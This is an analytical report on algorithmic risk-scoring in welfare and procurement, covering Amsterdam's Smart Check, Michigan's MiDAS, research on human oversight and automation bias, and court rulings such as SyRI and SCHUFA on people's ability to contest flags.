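When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators. The investigators can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant, or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening and send fewer people to investigators, a larger share of whom would have real problems. The city predicted that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

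Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. They also chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affects the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the tool in the Algorithm Register, one employee then had to confirm that the case was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

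The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. The label was whether an application had been "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that this was open to interpretation.

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients, did not. The council's criticism led the city to drop age and some other variables, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate.

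### What the first tests found

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff then investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
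| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, since a flag on a Dutch person was more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that staff considered 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating. Because these base rates were so far apart, some of the measures were bound to disagree.

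The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged; by the third, the wrongful-flag rate, they were 70% more likely. The figures differ because the second measure divides by everyone in the group, including those who did have something to investigate. A group with few faultless applicants can therefore look well treated even if the model flags most of its faultless applicants. The third measure is better for judging how the system treats faultless applicants.

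The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, who had the opposite tendency and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, changing how much past cases counted when the model learned. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had been worth investigating and more to those whose applications had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. As a result, features associated with a non-Western nationality became weaker signs of a problem. Such techniques are common, and Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) notes that computer scientists have developed many of them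 over the past decade.

The reweighting almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants by the city's chosen measure. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and so did the gap between full-time parents and everyone else. Lighthouse Reports argues that a trade-off between such measures is mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ. That claim is a little too strong, because a more accurate model can reduce several gaps at once. A perfect model would have no wrong flags in any group, though it would still flag some groups more often than others.

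Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, objected that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide discrimination against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Testing every combination of characteristics is impractical because the groups soon become too small to measure reliably.

### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city let the corrected model screen nearly 1,600 real applications. It met neither of the city's goals. The number of investigations went up, and the share that found a problem barely changed. The model was also now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

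A plausible explanation for the extra investigations is that more than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on so many problem cases tends to score ordinary applicants too high. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

The new bias is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but the city had made no attempt to correct for sex. Some of the gap could be chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. An unbiased model would produce a gap that large by chance about one time in six. The result is weak evidence of bias against women, but it gave the city no reason to think the model was fair.

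Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify a model with enormous bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Stopping live use was reasonable, since the model could cause harm and was finding no more problems than the caseworkers. But the city could have kept testing the model as it had in 2022, without consequences for applicants.

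Smart Check had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city's public description, last changed in September 2025, marks the tool as out of use. It still lists the tool's advantages, including that it treats groups more equally and selects applications better than staff do, though the pilot supported neither claim.

### Rotterdam and France

Rotterdam was far less careful. From 2017 to 2021, it used a model to score its welfare recipients and investigated those with the highest scores, according to *rotterdam risk score*, a website about the model. The city later agreed to give journalists the model's code and accidentally included the training data, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023).

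The journalists found that the model was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that the model considered people's clothing and fluency in Dutch. A record of someone's clothing is a caseworker's impression, so any prejudice in it can affect the score. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

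The city had stopped using the model about two years before the 2023 investigation, although the Pulitzer Center credits the investigation with forcing the city to suspend the system. Amsterdam and Leiden have also dropped an older scorecard that treated a person's sex, education, neighbourhood and parenthood as risk factors.

CNAF's score is used nationwide, so a bias in it could affect far more people. The agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias. In October 2024, 15 organisations, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, asked France's highest administrative court to stop the model's use. They argue that it discriminates against people with low incomes and people with disabilities. The case was still under way in June 2025.

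CNAF may have a partial defence. People whose income changes often, or who combine work with a disability allowance, have to follow more complicated rules and probably make more mistakes, which a model that predicts overpayments will pick up. But that is a reason to simplify the rules or help people report their income, not to treat them as likely fraudsters. The agency also cannot show that the gap matches the real difference in errors if it has never checked.

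### The British welfare department

The DWP has tested at least one of its models for bias. In December 2024 the Guardian reported on an internal assessment of a model that looks for fraud in Universal Credit claims. The assessment found statistically significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not yet tested for differences by race, sex or religion. It considered the model reasonable and proportionate to use because a person made the final decision, but a person who sees only flagged claims cannot correct a bias in who gets flagged.

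In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how both rates differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and said the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

The word "directly" allows for a model that selects claims for some other kind of check. In November 2026, reports emerged of a limited live test of a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review. The test is compatible with the October statement, because a review checks whether a claim is correct and need not start as a fraud investigation. But the distinction may not matter much to a claimant who has to produce bank statements. The department could answer the MP's question for reviews too,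 by publishing how often it selects people from each group and how often it finds an error.

### Why a bias test needs sensitive data

Comparing wrong flags between ethnic groups requires some information about who belongs to which group. A government that doesn't collect this information can't use it to discriminate directly, but it also can't find out whether a proxy is having the same effect. The American researchers had to estimate race from people's names and where they lived, which is one reason their result is a range.

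The Dutch tax agency used nationality data unlawfully, which shows why people may not want governments to hold such data. But the agency now needs some of that data to test whether its current tools discriminate.

In a February letter, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reviewed the agency's plan for these tests. *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (Monterie, 2026) summarises the position the authority took on the data in September. The agency may use sensitive personal data it already lawfully holds to test its automated selection tools for bias, but only where this is strictly necessary to prevent discrimination, and with extra protection for people's rights.

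The permission is temporary and applies only to this agency, which is supposed to look for a permanent solution in the meantime, possibly through experimental legislation. If the agency finds bias, it may not simply add a protected characteristic to the tool as another factor, and its corrections must not lead to arbitrary selection. The regulator noted that correcting bias can make a tool less accurate. Amsterdam's method might be acceptable under these conditions, since nationality affected the training weights but was not one of the features used to score people. This is uncertain because the regulator did not explain how the agency should fix a biased tool.

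In November the regulator concluded that the agency was still doing too little to prevent discrimination in automated selection, according to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026).

Outsiders can test a model without seeing anyone's personal data. European privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so journalists wrote the tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back only totals. The journalists had to trust the city not to alter the numbers. They saw no sign that it had, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. An independent regulator with access to the records could run the same tests without having to trust the agency.

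### Random selection and human selection

Random selection gives everyone the same chance of being checked. In the example with groups A and B, the tool flagged 480 people and identified 320 irregular claims. If officials checked 480 people at random, they would expect to find only 96 irregular claims and to check 384 honest people instead of 160. The wrongful-flag rate would be the same in both groups, but it would be 24% instead of 10%. Honest people in both groups would be worse off than with the tool.

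The result would be even worse in Amsterdam if the Participation Council's figure of 3% is right, because 97 of every 100 random checks would find no fraud. Checking everyone would also treat applicants equally. The city visited every applicant at home until 2007, but few applicants would want to return to that for the sake of equality.

A small number of random checks is still valuable, for the same reasons as random audits in procurement. They can also show whether the model misses more irregular claims in one group than in another. An agency could make 5% or 10% of its checks random and keep those brief, since it has no grounds to suspect the people it selects.

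When Amsterdam stopped the pilot, it went back to human selection, even though its own tests had found that caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to human selection was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias but postponed it several times.

Caseworkers have some advantages over a model. They can ask an applicant about something odd before calling in investigators, and they do not all have the same prejudices. But their bias is harder to detect and correct, since they may not know why a file looked suspicious to them. A city can test a model on thousands of old applications before it affects anyone. It should check caseworkers' choices too, by recording whom they flag and how often they are right, even if it never uses a model.

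Some critics would rather change what governments look for. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, thinks it is almost impossible to prevent discrimination in algorithms completely, and suggests it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model could also be biased and might overlook the people who most need help. But people flagged by mistake would usually only receive an unnecessary letter offering them money.

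## Does a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

Governments often defend a flagging system by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, as the DWP did with its Universal Credit model. How much this protects people depends on how many wrong flags the reviewer rejects. In the imaginary procurement example, the tool flagged 160 corrupt contracts and 980 clean ones. Suppose a careful reviewer rejects 80% of the wrong flags but also 10% of the correct ones. That leaves 144 corrupt contracts and 196 clean ones. Precision rises from 14% to 42%, but most of the contracts still flagged are clean. If the reviewer approves every flag, precision stays at 14%.

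Reviewers need time. An officer who must close 400 flags in a 40-hour week has six minutes for each. They also need enough skill to recognise a wrong flag, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training them on cases the system is known to have got wrong. Finally, they need the authority to overrule a flag without harming their careers, which is difficult if managers judge them by how many cases they close.

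Reviewers also need evidence that did not come from the system. An officer who sees only a benefit claim and an averaged income will find the same discrepancy as the software, however long they spend on the case.

Even an ideal reviewer cannot correct mistakes they never see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers.

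### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency started using MiDAS, a $47 million computer system. It was designed to work without human intervention, according to a state document cited in FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). When records about a claim conflicted, MiDAS sent a questionnaire to resolve the conflict and look for intentional misrepresentation, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023). The system could then issue a fraud finding based on whatever information it had. Government Technology reported that it did this without human backup until August 2015, in cases going as far back as 2007.

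Many of the findings relied on the same kind of averaging as Robodebt, but over a quarter instead of a year. Someone who worked for the first six weeks of the quarter and claimed benefits for the other seven would seem to have hidden pay for those seven weeks. In Australia this calculation produced a debt, but in Michigan it also produced an accusation of fraud. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

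Michigan eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and its Unemployment Insurance Agency published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the finding | Findings | Share reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |

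An often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier check of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.

The table can't establish that investigators prevented about half of the mistakes, even though it seems to show this. The cases that went to investigators may have been different from the start. The review also covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so it left out anyone whom an investigator had cleared. The 44% is therefore the share of findings with staff involvement that failed a later check, not the share of wrong flags that staff stopped.

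Still, 9,900 is a lot of unsound findings for people to let through. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's 2017 progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, helps explain why. By May 2017 the agency had rechecked 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding rested on averaged wages. Another 15% came after the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information, which a reviewer with enough time could have tried to do before accusing anyone.

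A reversal does not prove that the claimant was owed the money. The agency reversed cases based on averaged earnings unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers were often reluctant to do. In its final report, the agency said that most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. A conflict between two records can reveal an overpayment but is weak evidence of intent, so MiDAS was unsuited to deciding who had committed fraud even when its calculations were correct.

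Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The state also agreed to broad reforms in 2017, according to Bridge Michigan. In a separate class action, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The state settled that autumn for $20 million.

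### Automation bias and selective agreement

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of automation bias. People may fail to act because the system gave no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence against it. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

Selective agreement is a different problem, in which people follow advice mainly when it fits what they already believe, such as a stereotype about an ethnic group. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical of the computer may reduce automation bias but do little about selective agreement, because they may be sceptical only of advice they dislike.

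Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both in three Dutch experiments. In the first, 605 people read a prediction about teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Those who were told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it. This is evidence against special deference to machines, but people may still defer too much to algorithms and human experts alike.

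The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and showed neither bias. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the officials may also have known which answer would look good in a survey.

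*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, examined whether professionals would stop a discriminatory system. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had already done an arithmetic task or played a game that measured whether they repaid money. The professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen had performed.

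One group made its choices without AI. Another received recommendations from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and a third from a "fair" model that left both out. The researchers warned the second group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both models to about the same limited extent. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model.

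The generic model still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. The fair model removed that gap, while the generic model reversed it, putting women at a disadvantage. The fair model did not reduce the bias over nationality. Reviewers can therefore reject much of a model's advice and still adopt some of its bias, even after a warning.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic model more often when its advice matched their own preferences. But they also found that those preferences had about the same influence with AI as without it. The advice and the preferences may have influenced decisions independently, so the experiment is weak evidence that people agree with the model selectively.

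The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals, who tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions were right. A benefits officer who never learns what happened after a case was closed lacks the same feedback.

People copied the AI more closely in a University of Washington experiment, described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices showed the same bias as the suggestions. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little reason other than the AI's suggestions to prefer one over another.

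### When people improve on the score

A randomised trial in child protection had much better results. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a US county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The trial had a sample of 4,681, and the teams could consult a score for some families but not for others. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. Using it was voluntary, and the teams did so in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

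Children in the group with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated more of the children who later turned out to be at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health, without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. They also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, without a detectable increase in harm, though Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

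The model calculated the score from the family's past records. The workers also had the new allegation, which the model did not use. Their discussion notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through the family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. The gains were largest in complicated cases.

This probably explains much of the difference from Michigan, where staff often worked from the same quarterly wage total as the computer. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also saw only the characteristics that the generic model used. Group discussion may have helped too, since the score improved fairness more in larger teams.

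Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate is weaker than their other evidence because it relies on simulations; the county could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide by itself. It is unclear whether the benefits would persist in an office where one person, under pressure to close cases, reviews each flag.

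### Does review make bad systems acceptable?

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He found that most research gave little reason to expect any of these approaches to work. People often overrule an algorithm's good advice and accept its bad advice, and explanations can make them trust a wrong recommendation more.

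He argues that these policies can do harm as well as fail. An agency can use the promise of human review to adopt a tool it could not otherwise justify. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who approved the result. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigative work.

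Green finds a similar problem in *State v Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores when sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to show a judge a score that may never change the sentence.

*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes an experiment in which adding a human made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate. The public may therefore accept a worse system because human review reassures them.

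Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the proposed human review works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. This would place the burden on the people who choose the system instead of the officer who receives its flags.

The child protection trial contradicts the strongest version of Green's claim, that people cannot usefully oversee algorithms. Green accepts that oversight could improve somewhat, for example if reviewers made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) examines when oversight works, considering the design of the system, the individual reviewer and their working conditions.

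A law can easily neglect reviewers' working conditions. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help overseers become aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness of the bias does not give an officer more than six minutes to review each file.

Another reply is to use several layers of oversight instead of relying on one person, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes. A reviewer can ignore the AI's evaluation in a single case, while others monitor the whole system and can switch it off. This would have helped in Michigan, where an investigator with one file might not have known that averaging was producing thousands of unsound accusations. Someone looking at all the reversals would have noticed.

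The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that the law should require tests of whether oversight works. An agency could run one cheaply by mixing 100 flags it knows are wrong into its reviewers' ordinary files, and stopping the process before any of them affected a claimant. If the reviewers approved 60, the agency could no longer cite human review as a safeguard without explaining why they had missed so many. Green's criticism applies most strongly to agencies that have never tried to test whether their reviewers catch errors.

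### Selecting a case and deciding it

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A system that stops a benefit by itself clearly makes such a decision. It is less obvious whether a system that only selects which claims an official will read does too.

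The Dutch data protection authority addressed this in October 2024, in advice to the minister responsible for the tax agency. It concluded that selecting files is not a fully automated decision if the selection only determines which ones staff will handle, and any significant effects come after meaningful human intervention. In that case the agency needs no special legislation, provided that it meets five conditions, listed in the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026):

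- it checks for discrimination beforehand and deals with any it finds
- it repeats the check periodically
- legal effects follow only after meaningful human intervention
- the selection has no other significant effect on the person
- the person can find out about the selection if a decision follows

By this test, the timing of human review matters as much as whether it happens. In the British Child Benefit checks of 2025, HMRC suspended payments before asking for evidence, so the selection had a serious effect even though staff later reviewed the case. An unannounced home visit by Amsterdam's investigators is harder to classify, because it does not change anyone's benefit but many people would consider it a significant intrusion.

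The Dutch government published its response in June 2026, together with research on how public agencies select cases. The agencies said an employee always examined a selected file before making any decision with legal effects. The government concluded from this that there was always meaningful human intervention.

That conclusion is too strong, since an employee can open every file and still approve every flag. Green notes British regulators' warning that a decision can still fall under Article 22 if a human merely "rubber-stamped" it. The Dutch response gives no figures on how often staff disagreed with a selection or found nothing wrong. It also acknowledges that the research was too limited to draw general conclusions about public agencies.

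The agencies had not yet fully met other conditions. They had taken first steps to test for discrimination, but did not yet do so routinely. They also did not tell people in their decisions that risk selection had played a role, although some agencies were working on this. The government found that agencies needed clearer guidance on which tools count as risk selection and which effects count as significant. It promised further research and tools for testing for bias.

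### Why procurement reviewers often have better evidence

An investigator who receives a procurement flag usually has to gather evidence before anyone can be punished. In the Jiangshan lighting case, the odd evaluation score could not prove bribery. As 吕 explains, investigators have to question people, obtain documents and trace money to establish what happened. These steps produce the independent evidence that Michigan's reviewers often lacked. If the flag is wrong, the investigator will often find nothing and drop the case.

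The protection is incomplete. The same article warns that investigators who treat an alert as fact may judge too early. Someone who already expects collusion may read an ordinary phone call between two firms as confirmation. The article recommends keeping a clear record of the data and reasoning behind each alert so that people can check it.

Reviewers also have less reason to look for evidence when the government can act without proof of wrongdoing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs said its staff had reviewed the contracts it cancelled after a faulty script marked them as "munchable". But the reviewers did not have to establish misconduct, because a government can usually end a contract without proving any.

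Welfare agencies could adopt a version of the procurement rule and let reviewers confirm a flag only if the file contains relevant evidence that the system did not use, such as a weekly pay record or an answer from the claimant. In Michigan, this would have blocked every fraud finding that rested only on averaged wages, even if the reviewer missed the mistake.

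## Can a person or firm challenge a flag?

The people and firms under suspicion often have the evidence that a reviewer lacks. A claimant knows which weeks they worked, and a builder knows why its price was so low. They can use this knowledge only if they have a practical way to challenge the flag (contestability). That takes six steps:

1. Notice: the agency tells them that a system flagged them.
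2. Reasons: it explains what looked wrong.
3. Access: they can see the data about them and learn how the system used it.
4. A chance to answer: they can reply before a payment stops or a bid fails.
5. Independent review: someone who did not make the decision can consider new evidence and change it.
6. Correction: the agency fixes the same mistake for everyone it affected.

A failure at one step can make the later ones useless. For example, someone who never learns of a flag cannot challenge it before a tribunal, however good the tribunal is.

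Five court rulings between 2020 and 2025 dealt with different steps.

| Ruling | Type of system | Main issue |
|---|---|---|
| SyRI, Netherlands, 2020 | Fraud detection | Notice and access |
| SCHUFA, EU, 2023 | Credit scoring | Whether a score is a decision |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria, EU, 2025 | Credit scoring | Reasons and access |
| BOSCO, Spain, 2025 | Eligibility for an electricity discount | Access to source code |
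| Social Relief of Distress, South Africa, 2025 | Eligibility for a cash grant | Faulty checks and appeals |

Only SyRI was built to detect fraud. The two credit rulings still matter for welfare because they interpret the GDPR, which also binds public agencies in the EU.

### SyRI: flagged without knowing it

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) let Dutch agencies combine their records, across 17 broad categories of data, to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The system gave people points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones (The Hague District Court, 2020). A total above a cut-off was a potential hit. Labour inspectorate staff then removed what they took to be false positives and filed a risk report on each remaining person.

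A risk report could stay in a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask about it, but the law did not require anyone to tell the person it concerned. The government announced each project in its official gazette, and people could ask whether they were in the register, though very few would think to do so. Otherwise, they found out only if an investigation followed.

Several civil society groups and two individuals challenged the law. The state refused to show the risk model even to the court, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour to it. It described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared facts, but the judges had no way to check this. They found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report, and they could not tell whether the model discriminated. Discrimination was a serious concern because the government had used SyRI only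 in neighbourhoods it labelled as problem areas.

The court held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The system was too opaque, it could use too much data, and no independent body reviewed each project beforehand.

The court accepted that benefit fraud was serious enough to justify combining records, and it did not object to risk profiles in principle. It left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR. It also declined to order the state to disclose the models to the claimants, partly because they could seek disclosure through a separate administrative procedure. But the law needed to provide either insight into the model or other safeguards to make up for the secrecy, and it provided neither.

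The government did not appeal, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al v Netherlands*. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that the Dutch employment agency began reviewing its own fraud systems and that many municipal councils questioned similar local systems. A later Dutch law lets four partnerships of organisations share personal data. Under this law, in force since March 2025, people receive a notice when the organisations exchange their data, according to the IT news site Computable. This improves the first step, but people still do not learn from the notice whether anyone suspects them, or why.

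### When does a score count as a decision?

A bank in Germany refused someone a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and the bank made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court noted that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that the score could count as an automated decision even if bank staff took part.

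Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA could reply that it had not refused the loan. The same problem can arise in welfare when one agency calculates a risk score and another acts on it.

The ruling makes the legal status of a score depend on what officials do with it. The score looks like a decision if they stop payments in 95 of every 100 flagged cases, and more like a lead if they investigate and clear 60. The court did not set a percentage. But the person affected cannot argue that the score was in effect a decision if the agency keeps no record of how often its staff reject a flag.

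The ruling did not give the applicant a loan. The case went back to the German court, which had to examine whether national law had a valid exception, according to Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023).

The second credit case concerned what people can learn about such a decision. A phone company refused a customer in Austria a contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court had already ruled that Dun & Bradstreet owed the customer an explanation, but the Vienna city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling refused to.

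In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the EU Court of Justice held that a company must explain, in a way the customer can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula is not enough, but the company does not have to hand over its algorithm. It can, for example, say how different data would have changed the result. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that if the company claims an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

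Many claimants would find this more useful than source code. In the earlier Robodebt example, the person would have seen the mistake immediately if the agency had written: "We assumed that you earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If you earned nothing while you were on benefits, you do not owe us anything."

However, this right applies to automated decisions, so an agency might not have to explain a score that only selects which claims an official examines. The GDPR also lets countries restrict the right by law for purposes such as taxation and social security. People whom a fraud model has selected for a check may therefore have the weakest right to an explanation.

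### BOSCO and the source code

The BOSCO program checks who qualifies for Spain's *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. Civio, a Spanish transparency group, concluded that the program was rejecting some eligible people, such as certain recipients of survivors' pensions. In 2018 Civio asked for the source code. The government refused, and two lower courts accepted its arguments about intellectual property and security.

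In September 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court ruled that Civio had a right to the code. It reasoned that when the state uses software to determine people's rights, the public must be able to check how the software works. The ruling was about access to the code, so it did not by itself restore anyone's discount.

The case for publishing the code was unusually strong because BOSCO is supposed to apply eligibility rules that are already public. Reading the code shows whether the program follows the law, but gives a dishonest applicant little help. A fraud model's code, by contrast, might reveal which behaviour attracts attention. It might also reveal less than people expect, since a machine-learning model's behaviour depends largely on weights learned from past cases. Even error-free code can reject an eligible household if its income record is out of date.

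### An appeal that could not consider new evidence

Applicants rejected for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant had a right of appeal, but it was often useless. The grant pays R370 a month (about $23) to working-age adults with little or no income. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks applicants against government records on tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and checks with their banks whether they received more than R624 that month. The bank check counted every deposit as income, including gifts, loans and money the applicant was holding for a relative.

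People could appeal online within 90 days, but they could not submit evidence they had left out of the original application. The application form had no place for extra information, so if the agency rejected someone because of an outdated employment record, that person had no way to show that the job had ended.

In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), decided in January 2025, Judge Twala of the High Court of South Africa struck down the online-only application, the ban on new evidence and both automated checks. The government had argued that applicants should keep their details in its databases up to date. Twala called this absurd, because the databases belong to the government. The government conceded that the appeals were too narrow, but Twala thought even a better appeal would take too long for people who need the grant to buy food.

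The number of people wrongly rejected is uncertain. The organisations that brought the case cited a 2021 estimate that the checks rejected 35% of eligible people, or about 4.5 million. Researchers inferred this from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs, rather than by counting wrongly rejected applicants.

Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations came in. In *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley blames the digital application process. But the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350, which must explain part of the fall.

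*Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2025) reported in March 2025 that Twala had allowed the government to appeal. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at the hearing the organisations cited a 33% error rate in the database checks and said that 99% of applicants' appeals failed.

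allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports that the High Court found the appeals repeated the same faulty checks, so a 99% failure rate does not show that nearly everyone who appealed was ineligible. If 100 of every 1,000 people who appealed were eligible and only 10 appeals succeeded, at least 90 eligible people would go without the grant.

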